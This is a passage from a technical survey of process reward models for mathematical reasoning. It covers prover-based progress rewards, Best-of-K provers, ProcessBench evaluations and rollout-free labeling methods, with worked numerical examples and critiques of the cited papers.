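|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 24.4% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath 13B | 18.4% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
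| Llama 3 70B | 37.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

The 11.6-point gain for the Llama model is atypical, and part of it comes from the standard PRM getting worse as it had more solutions to choose from. With eight solutions, the standard PRM reached 43.6% and PQM, using the same margin, reached 47.6%. For the other two models, PQM was better with one margin and worse with the other, and differences of two or three points on 500 problems could be due to chance. Results were more consistent on GSM-Plus, a set of modified grade-school problems, where the better margin added 1.6 to 4.3 points in Best-of-128 selection. In beam search on MATH-500, PQM beat the standard PRM by about five points with each of two smaller models.

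The large drop at the first mistake seems to be the most useful part of the theory. Without a margin, accuracy for the MetaMath model fell from 44.6% to 36.4% in a separate set of training runs. Li and Li also tried the complete ranking, in which later wrong steps must score lower than earlier ones. With a margin of 4, this reduced all three models' accuracy by 2.2 to 4.4 points. They blame the training labels, which mark every step after the first failure as wrong without checking it.

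These experiments support comparing steps within a solution, but they don't show that success values are a better target than correctness. Both PRMs learned from the same labels, and the training loss imposed the ranking without measuring how likely each prefix was to succeed. Li and Li also don't propose adding up the values as rewards. They derive a step's reward from the advantage, which agrees with Jia, Rakhlin and Xie.

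## Measuring progress under a separate prover policy

A developer who rewards progress has to choose the policy under which to measure it. Setlur and colleagues argue for a separate policy, the prover, instead of the base policy the developer wants to improve.

### A search that drops the most useful step

Their argument starts with a beam search that keeps two partial solutions at a time. The base policy has written three candidate next steps for each.

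| Prefix | Step | Value before | Value after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| First | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| First | 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Second | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Second | 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Second | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Ranking by success value keeps the steps that lead to 0.70 and 0.55, both from the first prefix, even though one of them lowered the chance of success by 0.05. The search drops the step from the second prefix that raised the chance of success by 0.20, so it keeps nothing from that prefix.

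Ranking by value may be reasonable here. If the base policy finished each of the two kept solutions once, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.30 × 0.45, or 86.5%. Keeping the steps at 0.70 and 0.50 would give 85%. The case for the second prefix depends on the rest of the search. Setlur and colleagues argue that a search should explore varied prefixes early, when many steps remain. Variety also offers some protection if the PRM has overestimated one of the prefixes.

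### The effective reward

Setlur and colleagues score each step by what they call the effective reward:

Q^π(*s*, *a*) + α × A^μ(*s*, *a*)

Here π is the base policy, μ is the prover and α is a weight. The first term favors prefixes from which the base policy is likely to succeed, and the second favors steps that help the prover. In the example, we can use the base policy's progress in place of the prover's. With α = 0.5, the three best steps score 0.75, 0.60 and 0.525, so the search keeps one step from each prefix. With α below 0.2, it would still keep two steps from the first prefix.

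The researchers tuned α on held-out problems and chose 0.2 or 0.5 for search and 3 or 5 for training, depending on the base policy.

A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model that predicts the prover's progress, A^μ. In practice, the model learns to predict the prover's success value, and a step's progress is the prediction after the step minus the prediction before it.

Setlur and colleagues tested how well scores for unfinished solutions predicted whether the final answer would be right. At every step, the effective reward predicted this better than the learned success value did. An exact success value would be the probability of a right answer, so no other score could predict better. Part of the prover's benefit may therefore come from correcting errors in the learned value.

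### Why the base policy's own progress adds nothing in training

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly uses a policy gradient. For each sampled step, the method changes the model's parameters in the direction that makes the step more likely, ∇log π(*a* | *s*), multiplied by the credit the step receives. If the credit includes a term *b*(*s*) that depends only on the prefix, that term has no effect on average:

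Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) × ∇log π(*a* | *s*) × *b*(*s*) = *b*(*s*) × ∇Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) = *b*(*s*) × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1, so no update can raise them all. A reward term that is the same for every possible next step therefore doesn't change the average update. Researchers call such a term a baseline.

Now suppose the prover is the base policy itself. The effective reward becomes

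Q^π + αA^π = Q^π + α(Q^π − V^π) = (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π

The last term is a baseline. The rest is the credit from the outcome alone, multiplied by 1 + α, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Setlur and colleagues therefore conclude that the base policy's own progress adds nothing to outcome rewards in training. It can still change a beam search, which compares steps from different prefixes, but not if the base policy almost always fails, because its values are then near zero before and after every step, and so is its progress.

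A very weak or very strong prover is a poor measure of progress because its success rate barely changes from one step to the next. The weak prover fails from nearly every prefix, and the strong one succeeds from nearly every prefix, including one that ends in a useless restatement or a mistake.

Setlur and colleagues tried to make a strong prover useful by reducing its reward for each further step it needed. They reasoned that a good step should let the prover finish sooner. But when they trained a 2-billion-parameter base policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover with this penalty did worse than an ordinary 2-billion-parameter prover. The researchers explain that strong provers tend to ignore the base policy's work and start their own solution, which takes about the same number of steps wherever the base policy left off.

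### Separating steps without reversing their order

Setlur and colleagues turn these observations into a theorem about how much one small update improves the base policy:

improvement ≥ β × η × (average variance of A^μ + average of A^μ × A^π)

η is the learning rate and β is a positive constant. The first term, which they call distinguishability, measures how differently the prover rates the steps that the base policy might write from the same prefix. The second, alignment, is negative if the prover tends to favor steps that lower the base policy's own chance of success. A good prover should therefore separate the base policy's steps without ranking them too differently. It doesn't have to be the stronger policy, and this distinguishes the method from imitation, where the learner copies a better teacher.

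The theorem assumes exact values and an idealized update that considers every possible next step. Setlur and colleagues note that, under this update, rewarding the prover's success value has the same effect as rewarding its progress, because the two differ by a baseline. The theorem therefore helps to choose a prover but gives no reason to prefer progress to value. To argue for progress, they rely on the beam example and on the lower noise of progress rewards in real training. In that training, rewarding a strong prover's success value produced a model that opened its answers by rephrasing the problem.

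The bound is also too optimistic, because the proof reverses the sign of a difference at one point. The improvement can be calculated directly. The update multiplies the probability of each step by about 1 + η(A^π + αA^μ), apart from an adjustment that keeps the total at 1. By the performance difference lemma, the gain is the average of A^π under the new probabilities. For a small update this gives

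improvement ≈ η × (average of (A^π)² + α × average of A^μ × A^π)

The prover appears only in the second term. Separating steps more widely increases the gain if the prover agrees with the base policy about which steps are better, and does more harm if it disagrees. The advice to look for both properties still holds, but variance in the prover's ratings does not guarantee a gain by itself.

### Best-of-K provers

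A convenient prover is the base policy with *K* tries and a perfect checker. Its success value follows from the base policy's, *q*:

Q = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*

A model that predicts *q* is enough to calculate Q, so no extra rollouts are necessary. The table shows the progress the prover assigns to one step on a hard problem and one on an easier problem.

| Change in *q* | *K* = 1 | *K* = 2 | *K* = 4 | *K* = 8 | *K* = 32 |
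|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00001 |

With four tries, the step on the hard problem raises the prover's chance of success from 0.19 to 0.34, a gain of 0.16 compared with 0.05 for a single try. The step on the easier problem raises it from 0.76 to 0.97, so the gain shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21. With 32 tries, the prover almost always solves the easier problem from either prefix, so its success rate no longer distinguishes them.

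When the difference in *q* is small, the prover multiplies it by about *K*(1 − *q*)^(*K*−1). This factor is largest when *K* is about 1/*q*. The best prover therefore has about 20 tries for a prefix with a 5% chance of success and about three for one with a 30% chance, so no single *K* suits every problem. With *K* = 4, the factor is above 1 only where *q* is below about 0.37, so the prover mainly strengthens the signal on prefixes from which the base policy usually fails. Setlur and colleagues found *K* = 4 a good choice for search with most of their base policies.

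Q always rises with *q*, so a Best-of-*K* prover ranks the next steps from a single prefix exactly as the base policy does, and its alignment can't be negative. It also has no information of its own, since it gives two steps the same score if the base policy is equally likely to succeed after either. When *q* is much smaller than 1/*K*, the prover's progress is about *K* times the base policy's. Setlur and colleagues calculate that the variance then grows with *K*², which in their theorem means a much larger improvement. The prover's contribution, calculated directly, grows only with *K*.

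### The planted sub-sequence experiment

Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task in which they could calculate success values almost exactly. A small neural network generates sequences of ten symbols from an alphabet of 15. It receives a reward of 1 if the sequence contains a hidden run of five symbols, such as 3, 6, 0, 3, 5, and 0 otherwise, even if four of the five are in place.

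The prover is a hand-written program that has access to the hidden run. Whenever the latest symbols match the start of the run, it gives the correct next symbol a weight of γ and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. If each of the others has a weight of 1, the prover continues the run correctly 42% of the time with γ = 10 and 88% of the time with γ = 100. The base policy started as an imitation of a weak prover with γ = 5, which would continue the run correctly 26% of the time under the same assumption.

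The base policy reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 training iterations with a prover at γ = 10 and α = 1, compared with more than 10,000 with the outcome reward alone. The prover helped only if γ was between 8 and 15. Weaker provers rarely completed the run even from a good start, and stronger ones completed it about equally often from good and bad starts, so progress was close to zero either way.

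Training with the progress reward also made the base policy's samples more useful before it had mastered the task. After 100 iterations, the chance of finding the hidden run in at least one of *N* samples grew with *N* about five times as fast as it did under outcome training. The policy had learned from the progress reward to write parts of the run, and it could sometimes complete the rest by luck.

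The experiment shows that a well-chosen prover can greatly speed up learning when the outcome gives little guidance. It is less informative about how to find such a prover, because this one was designed using the answer. All the helpful provers were stronger than the initial base policy, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker prover can get training started. The evidence that weaker provers can help comes from the mathematics tests, where a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training a 9-billion-parameter base policy.

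### New solutions or more rollouts

A developer with a fixed budget for training a PAV can use it for new solutions, which provide more varied prefixes, or for more rollouts per prefix, which make the labels more accurate. Setlur and colleagues compared different splits by how well the resulting PAVs guided a beam search. It was better to put more of a small budget into new solutions and more of a large one into rollouts.

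The dataset contains more than 300,000 labeled prefixes for each base policy, with 20 rollouts per prefix. Individual progress labels are still rough, with a standard error of about 0.16 when success values are near 0.5.

PAVs also guided search better when trained on data collected with a strategy called "first pit" than when trained on random solutions, especially when there were few solutions to start from. The strategy looks for a promising prefix from which a solution later fails, finds the first step after which no rollout succeeds, and labels every prefix up to that point. This concentrates labels around large drops in value, where progress is easiest to measure.

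### Why the prover matters although any policy's advantage will do

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that the advantages of any policy preserve the best policy. This is compatible with the result that it matters how weak or strong the prover is, because the two results are based on different ways of crediting steps.

Let *R* be the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a training method gives each step credit for the outcome and for all progress from that step onward. The progress terms telescope, so the credit for step *h* is

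*R* + α[A^μ(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ) + A^μ(*s*ₕ₊₁, *a*ₕ₊₁) + …] = *R* + α[*R* − V^μ(*s*ₕ)] = (1 + α)*R* − αV^μ(*s*ₕ)

The average of *R* over the base policy's continuations is Q^π(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ). On average, the credit is therefore

(1 + α)Q^π(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ) − αV^μ(*s*ₕ)

The prover appears only in the second term, which is a baseline because it depends on the prefix and not on the step. The choice of prover therefore affects how noisy the updates are but not their average, which is the same as with outcome rewards at a higher learning rate.

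Setlur and colleagues credit a step only with its own progress:

Q^π(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ) + αA^μ(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ) = Q^π(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ) + αQ^μ(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ) − αV^μ(*s*ₕ)

The last term is again a baseline, but Q^μ(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ) differs from step to step and nothing cancels it. The base policy learns to write steps from which the prover is likely to succeed, in addition to steps from which the base policy itself is likely to succeed. This follows from the training objective of Setlur and colleagues, which adds up the prover's progress over prefixes that the previous version of the policy visited. These prefixes stay fixed when the policy changes, so a step earns no progress credit for the later prefixes it leads to.

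The two-step problem from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie shows what can go wrong. Its prover μ always finishes badly. Suppose the base policy always finishes well, so it only has to learn which plan to choose. With α = 1, the credits for the first step are:

| First step | Base policy's value | Prover's progress | Credit with all later progress | Credit with immediate progress only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
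| Plan C | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/3 | 7/6 |

Plan B correctly gets more credit than plan C when the credit includes all later progress. If only immediate progress counts, plan C gets more, and training moves the base policy towards the worse plan.

This example also contradicts the improvement theorem. If the base policy initially chooses each plan half the time, its own progress is +1/6 for plan B and −1/6 for plan C. The alignment term is then −1/24 and the variance of the prover's progress is 1/16. Their sum is positive, so the theorem would guarantee an improvement, yet the success rate falls. The direct calculation gives 1/36 − 1/24, which is negative, consistent with the fall.

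Crediting only immediate progress therefore lets the prover guide the base policy towards steps that the base policy wouldn't have learned from its own outcomes, but the guarantee about the best policy no longer applies.

### Choosing a prover and keeping it up to date

The base policy changes during training, so a prover that suits it at first may not suit it later. Setlur and colleagues list this as a limitation. They can check whether a given prover should help a given base policy, but they cannot automatically design good provers for each new version of the base policy. They suggest training the two together but leave this as an open problem. In their experiments, the prover stayed fixed and still helped after the base policy had outperformed it.

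*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a Best-of-*N* prover based on the current policy. The method already estimates the current policy's success values from rollouts, and converts them into the prover's values with the formula above. The prover therefore changes with the policy, and the method uses no PAV whose errors the policy could exploit.

The drawback is noise, because the paper sets *N* to the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, the prover's value is 0 if none succeed, 0.66 if one does and 0.90 if two do. A single lucky rollout can look like a lot of progress, much as it does with a hard label.

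*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) adapts the idea to reasoning models, which may make several attempts at a problem before they answer. It measures progress over whole attempts instead of single steps. The prover can be another model that guesses the best answer from the attempts so far, or the same model forced to stop thinking and answer. An attempt makes progress if it raises the chance that the prover's answer is right.

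The second option keeps the prover up to date and limits its strength, since the prover has no time to repair mistakes. But an attempt that only rules out a wrong approach may earn little reward, even if it would help the model later.

### Problems that the base policy never solves

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) challenges the method most directly. Because no official code was available, Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own version and tested it on a path-finding task. The model is given a list of connections that form a star with ten branches of ten nodes each, and it must write the path from the center to a given endpoint. The base policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, never produced a correct path, so it could not learn from outcome rewards.

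At first the prover never succeeded either, so every progress reward was zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then trained two stronger models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the problems, and used the Best-of-4 version of each as a prover. These gave nonzero progress for about 50% and 60% of steps. The base policy still solved no problems, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the provers were too poorly aligned with the base policy.

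Another possible reason is that the provers were too strong. If all problems were equally hard, four tries would raise a success rate of 65% to 98.5% and a rate of 85% to more than 99.9%. Progress can be nonzero for half the steps and still be too small or too noisy to help.

In the direct calculation, if the base policy never succeeds, A^π is zero at every step, so both terms of the improvement are zero whatever the prover does. An update may still teach the policy steps that become useful later, but this isn't guaranteed. In the planted experiment, by contrast, the base policy could occasionally complete the run.

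All the methods worked on a small star with three branches of three nodes, where the base policy initially succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO, which uses the base policy's own advantages, needed fewer iterations than outcome training. This fits the argument that a policy's own progress can reduce noise without changing the average update. On the large star, Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded with ordinary outcome rewards after they mixed in easier problems with five branches of five nodes. If easier versions of a task exist, adding them may be simpler than finding a suitable prover.

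### Cost and blind spots

A separate prover also needs its own rollouts. When Lee and colleagues labeled solutions with eight rollouts from the main model and four from a smaller prover, labeling took 1.17 times as long and generated 2.38 times as many tokens as ordinary rollout labeling. Their measure of progress, based on answer probabilities instead of rollouts, took 16% of the time and used 2% of the tokens. Prakash and Buvanesh estimated progress with new rollouts during training, which made each iteration about five times slower. A trained PAV makes these new rollouts unnecessary, but its prediction errors then enter the reward.

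Even a perfect estimate of the prover's progress measures what helps the prover, which may not be what helps the base policy. If the prover can correct a certain kind of mistake, making that mistake doesn't lower the prover's chance of success, so only the first term of the effective reward can penalize it. The progress term can also penalize a valid method that the base policy finds but the prover can't continue. Suppose the first step of such a method raises the base policy's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.60 but lowers the prover's from 0.50 to 0.40. With α = 5, the step scores 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, while an empty remark that changes neither chance scores 0.30.

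## Tests of finding the first error

A PRM that has learned step correctness should be good at finding the first error in a solution. ProcessBench tests this ability, and several teams have used it to compare labels based on correctness, success values and progress.

### How ProcessBench scores a PRM

The PRM scores the steps in order, and the first step with a score below a chosen threshold counts as its reported error. F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions:

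F1 = 2 × *a*_flawed × *a*_flawless / (*a*_flawed + *a*_flawless)

A PRM that is right on 29.8% of the flawed solutions and 86.3% of the flawless ones gets an F1 of 44.3, well below the simple average of 58. This F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, rather than of precision and recall as usual.

The test is harder on longer solutions. If a PRM judges each valid step correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts every step of a ten-step solution with no errors only 74% of the time. The average F1 weights ProcessBench's four subsets equally. From easiest to hardest, they are GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

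### The same solutions with different labels

In the January 2025 experiment mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs that were built on the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and differed only in their training data. The team belongs to Alibaba's Qwen group and includes several of ProcessBench's creators. The table shows each PRM's F1 scores by subset.

| Labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
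|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Monte Carlo, same solutions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

Monte Carlo labels gave the best PRM on GSM8K but a very poor one on the olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels for the 860,000 solutions correctly located the first error in 12.1% of flawed solutions and reported an error in 45.6% of flawless ones. When trained on the judge's labels for the same solutions, the PRM located the first error in 22.3% of flawed solutions and reported an error in 4.6% of flawless ones.

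False negatives explain much of this pattern. They are rare on grade-school problems, but if the completer has only a 5% chance of succeeding from a valid prefix, all eight rollouts fail about two-thirds of the time. A PRM trained on these false negatives learns to mark valid but difficult steps as wrong.

The threshold may add to the problem. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports that the ProcessBench procedure is to choose it on GSM8K and apply it to all four subsets. A threshold that suits grade-school problems, where valid steps have high success values, will be too strict for olympiad problems, where valid steps often have low values. Correctness scores avoid this in principle, because a valid step should score near 1 on any problem.

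The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data failed differently. On Omni-MATH, it wrongly flagged an error in only 5.0% of flawless solutions, but found the first error in only 4.0% of flawed ones. Its training solutions came from older models and covered only GSM8K and MATH, so it may not have learned to recognize the mistakes that stronger models make on harder problems.

### What else differed between the PRMs

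The fairest comparison is between the judge's labels and the Monte Carlo labels for the same 860,000 solutions, but even that result depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scores 61.2 on ProcessBench when it judges the solutions itself. A weaker judge would presumably have produced worse labels, and a different completer would have changed the Monte Carlo labels.

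The human labels were made on a different set of solutions. PRM800K contains solutions to MATH problems by a version of GPT-4, and Lightman and colleagues sought out wrong solutions that their PRM scored highly. This choice of solutions may explain some of the human labels' ten-point lead over the judge's labels. Human annotators also produced ProcessBench's reference answers under a similar first-error rule, which favors a PRM trained on human labels. The amount of data can't explain the lead, since the human-labeled set is the smallest.

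More Monte Carlo data probably wouldn't have closed the gap either. In an earlier trial, Zhang and colleagues generated at least three million solutions, six to eight for each of about 500,000 problems. The PRM trained on them scored 40.2, almost the same as the one trained on 860,000. The team suggests that its Monte Carlo data beat Math-Shepherd's partly because there was more of it, but the two sets also differ in problems, solution generators and completers.

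### Keeping solutions on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. Their "consensus filtering" keeps a solution only if the judge and the rollouts place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the solutions that passed did much better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Training on the filtered set takes less compute, but labeling takes more, because every solution needs both a judgment and rollouts.

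The filter removes disputed solutions instead of correcting their labels. In the shirt example, a good judge would mark the false subtraction as the first error, but the original completer usually gives it a positive hard label, so the filter drops the solution. This removes many recovered errors from the training data, but it also keeps them from being labeled as correct steps.

Filtering also changed the comparison between hard and soft labels. Before filtering, PRMs trained on hard and soft labels had the same average F1, 40.2. After Zhang and colleagues filtered three million solutions down to 1.5 million, the PRMs trained on hard labels did clearly better, both on ProcessBench and at choosing answers. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a valid step only makes valid and invalid steps harder to tell apart, and that eight rollouts give a rough estimate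 anyway.

The filter may be another reason. When the judge and the rollouts agree on the first error, the hard labels up to that point match the judge's correctness labels, but the soft labels still contain the completer's success rate. A valid step on a hard problem might have a soft label of 0.25 even though the judge accepted it.

### Why the lowest threshold worked best

Zhang and colleagues recommend hard labels, which count a step as wrong only if all eight rollouts fail. One lucky recovery is then enough to make a wrong step count as correct, so they also tried raising the required success rate in increments of one eighth, using their three million unfiltered solutions. Performance on ProcessBench and in selecting answers got worse as the requirement rose.

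Zhang and colleagues don't explain this result directly, but it may arise because the risk of a false negative accumulates over the steps of a solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps, all valid, and the completer succeeds half the time after each of them. If a step needs one success in eight attempts to get a positive label, there is a 4% chance that at least one step is labeled negative. If it needs two, the chance is 30%. The PRM is then trained to treat a valid step as an error, and the valid steps after it are lost, because Zhang and colleagues remove all steps after the first negative one.

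A stricter rule catches some recovered errors. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, requiring two successes raises the chance of a negative label from 43% to 81%. But a stricter rule does little about errors the completer repairs easily. A wrong step with a 95% recovery rate would pass even if more than half of the rollouts had to succeed, while a valid step with a success value of 0.20 would fail 99% of the time under that rule. Raising the threshold therefore mostly penalizes difficult steps, and there are many chances for false negatives because any step in a flawless solution can be mislabeled, while a flawed solution has only one first error.

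### Flawed solutions with right answers

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. They are the most direct test of whether a PRM has learned to tolerate recovered errors. Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on human, judge and Monte Carlo labels, and found that human labels worked best on these solutions and Monte Carlo labels worst, the reverse of the order in answer selection.

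Their figures for individual PRMs vary widely. Across the four subsets combined, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in about 4% of these solutions, and the one trained on PRM800K in 33%. None of seven open PRMs from other teams exceeded 22%. The Qwen team's released PRMs, trained on consensus-filtered data, reached 56% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 72 billion.

The released PRMs did well even though the filter removes many recovered errors from their training data. They presumably learned what mistakes look like from solutions in which the completer failed to recover, and a mistake such as a false subtraction looks the same whether or not a later step corrects it.

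On ProcessBench as a whole, the released PRMs scored 73.5 and 78.3. Even the smaller one beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that helped label its data. The highest score in the comparison was 87.9, from OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that was prompted to look for errors but not specially trained as a PRM. These scores date from January 2025. General models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the best scores today are probably higher.

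### Absolute value, value ratio and effective reward

Labels based on progress might avoid the weakness of a fixed threshold, which treats a success value of 0.20 in the same way on an easy problem and a hard one. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, tested three rules on the same solutions, with 16 rollouts after each step:

- Absolute value: the ordinary hard label.
- Value ratio: the step is correct if the success value after it, divided by the value before it, exceeds a limit. The limit was 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one.
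- Effective reward: the step is correct if its effective reward, with a Best-of-4 prover, is positive. The weight α on the prover's progress was 0.4 for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one.

The table applies the larger model's settings to three steps from earlier examples, assuming that the success values are known exactly.

| Step | Change in value | Absolute value | Value ratio | Effective reward |
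|---|---|---|---|---|
| False subtraction, original completer | 0.80 to 0.30 | correct | wrong | correct |
| False subtraction, strong completer | 0.99 to 0.95 | correct | correct | correct |
| Valid but long multiplication | 0.60 to 0.15 | correct | wrong | wrong |

Only the value ratio catches the false subtraction, and only with the original completer. Both relative rules reject the valid multiplication. None of the three rules is equivalent to step correctness, so finding out which comes closest on real solutions takes an experiment.

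Xiong and colleagues used language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They first trained the models to divide their solutions into steps that each had a single purpose. They then labeled solutions to 40,000 problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. Labeling with the larger model took about 14 days on eight graphics processors.

They then trained two kinds of PRM on each set of labels. One was an ordinary classifier. The other, a StepWiser judge, writes an analysis of the step before giving a verdict. They trained the judge with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. The table shows the average F1 on ProcessBench.

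| Model size | Kind of PRM | Absolute value | Value ratio | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Classifier | 27.2 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| 1.5 billion | StepWiser judge | 36.1 | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| 7 billion | Classifier | 38.9 | 35.7 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | StepWiser judge | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.9 |

Relative labels have a clear advantage only in the last row of the table, where they lead by 6.7 and 8.1 points. Xiong and colleagues conclude that relative labels work better at every model size and in every test, but the value ratio was the worst label for both classifiers, and for the smaller judge the absolute label beat the effective reward. The appendix also gives different scores for the 7-billion-parameter classifiers, so the order of those three is uncertain.

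Part of that advantage could come from how Xiong and colleagues balanced the data, which they did by discarding labels from the larger class until half were positive. For the smaller model, 70.2% of the absolute labels were positive, compared with 56.5% of the ratio labels, so balancing removed about 40% of the absolute labels and 13% of the ratio labels. But the gap remained about as large when the team trained the larger judge without balancing, with scores of 40.0 for the absolute label, 47.9 for the ratio and 49.4 for the effective reward. Tuning could also have contributed, because only the relative labels had a setting that the team could adjust.

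The kind of PRM mattered more than the kind of label. With the effective reward, the larger model scored 39.7 as a classifier and 61.9 as a judge. The judge also did well on the hard problems in Omni-MATH, where even with absolute labels it scored 43.9, far above the Qwen team's 19.8 with similar labels.

A likely reason is that the judge is instructed to check whether the step contains an explicit error. It can already do this before any training by using the model's mathematical knowledge, and the rollout labels only adjust its verdicts. The smaller model has less of this knowledge, which may be why better labels didn't help it. The result supports using relative labels to train a capable judge, but it doesn't show that progress and correctness are the same.

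### A second test of value against effective reward

Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison with 4-billion-parameter PRMs trained on 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions. The average F1 was 27.7 with success values from rollouts and 36.6 with the effective reward.

The gap in F1 is large, but a second measure makes it less convincing. On the MATH subset, Lee and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. This was 75.9% for the success value and 75.7% for the effective reward, while their F1 scores on the same subset were 38.8 and 43.8.

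The ranking measure counts every step after the first error as wrong, which suits a success value because that value stays low after an uncorrected error. F1 instead depends on locating the first wrong step, where a drop in value is most informative. The effective reward may therefore help more with finding where an error starts than with recognizing a solution that has already gone wrong.

Lee and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on each test set. This makes all their scores somewhat too high, and it means the scores cannot be compared directly with those that use a threshold chosen on GSM8K.

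### Progress without rollouts

Another way to measure progress is to ask how much a step helps a model predict the right answer. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, trained a separate model to state the final answer directly after reading part of a solution. The information gain of step *j* is

log *p*(*Y* | steps up to *j*) − log *p*(*Y* | steps up to *j* − 1)

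where *Y* is the right answer. In effect this is progress on a logarithmic scale, under a prover that has to answer at once. The method rests on the assumption that a correct step adds information about the answer, and that after a step the model can't perform, later steps add none.

Ton and colleagues designed tests in which rollouts fail. In one, a simulated model applies five operations to a list of integers, and the third operation goes wrong exactly when the second has produced certain values. When the same model acts as the completer, it makes the same mistake every time, so rollouts fail wherever they start. The Monte Carlo method marked every step as wrong, including the correct ones. Information gain caught 98% of the wrong steps and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct ones.

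A similar problem arose with a real model, Llama 3 8B, which computed 3*x*, then 2*y*, then their sum, for numbers up to 100,000. It got 3*x* right 80% of the time and 2*y* 98% of the time, but the sum only 42% of the time, and it mostly failed at the sum when one number was large and the other small. Rollouts after the first two steps succeeded only 5% to 7% of the time, so the Monte Carlo method often attributed the later failure to these steps. The average information gain fell from 0.67 and 0.24 at the first two steps to 0.03 at the sum.

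The design of these tests puts rollouts at a disadvantage, because the completer shares the weakness of the model under test, and a stronger completer would do better. Ton and colleagues couldn't run the Monte Carlo method on PRM800K because the model that wrote those solutions isn't public, so they compared information gain only with an ORM there. On equal numbers of positive and negative steps, information gain classified 74% correctly and the ORM 69%. Information gain caught more of the wrong steps (84% against 55%) but also flagged more of the correct ones (37% against 18%).

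The averages on PRM800K show that progress and correctness can differ. Steps that annotators marked as positive had an average information gain of 0.168, negative steps 0.058 and neutral steps −0.011. Neutral steps are often valid restatements or simple remarks, yet they scored lower than wrong steps. Ton and colleagues left neutral steps out of the classification test. If they were included, a threshold on information gain would probably flag many valid steps that add nothing.

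Lee and colleagues extend this idea with contrastive mutual information. Their score also considers wrong answers:

score = (change in log *p* of the right answer) − (average change in log *p* of four wrong answers)

A step that doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one scores log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. A step that doubles all five probabilities, perhaps because it only makes the model more likely to give an answer, scores zero.

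The second term was essential. When Lee and colleagues used only the right answer, correct steps outscored wrong ones 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. With both terms, correct steps scored higher 76.5% of the time. The average F1 was 34.6, better than the 27.7 from rollout success values and slightly below the 36.6 from the effective reward. A hybrid that used rollouts for the beginning of each solution, where the probabilities are noisiest, scored 36.8. The main advantage is therefore that the labels are about as good as those from the effective reward and take much less compute.

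### Score changes in an outcome-trained model

Nikulkov needs neither rollouts nor step labels. A standard reward model learns only from its score at the end of a response, so its scores partway through are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* adds two penalties to the training loss:

0.1 × Σ (*r*ₖ₋₁ − *r*ₖ)² + 0.01 × Σ (*r*ₖ − *r*_final)²

Here *r*ₖ is the score after the *k*th token, a word or part of one. The first penalty discourages jumps between neighboring scores, and the second pulls every score towards the final one. The second is lowest when each score equals the average final score expected from that point, so the model learns something like a success value, although Nikulkov's checks show the match is only approximate.

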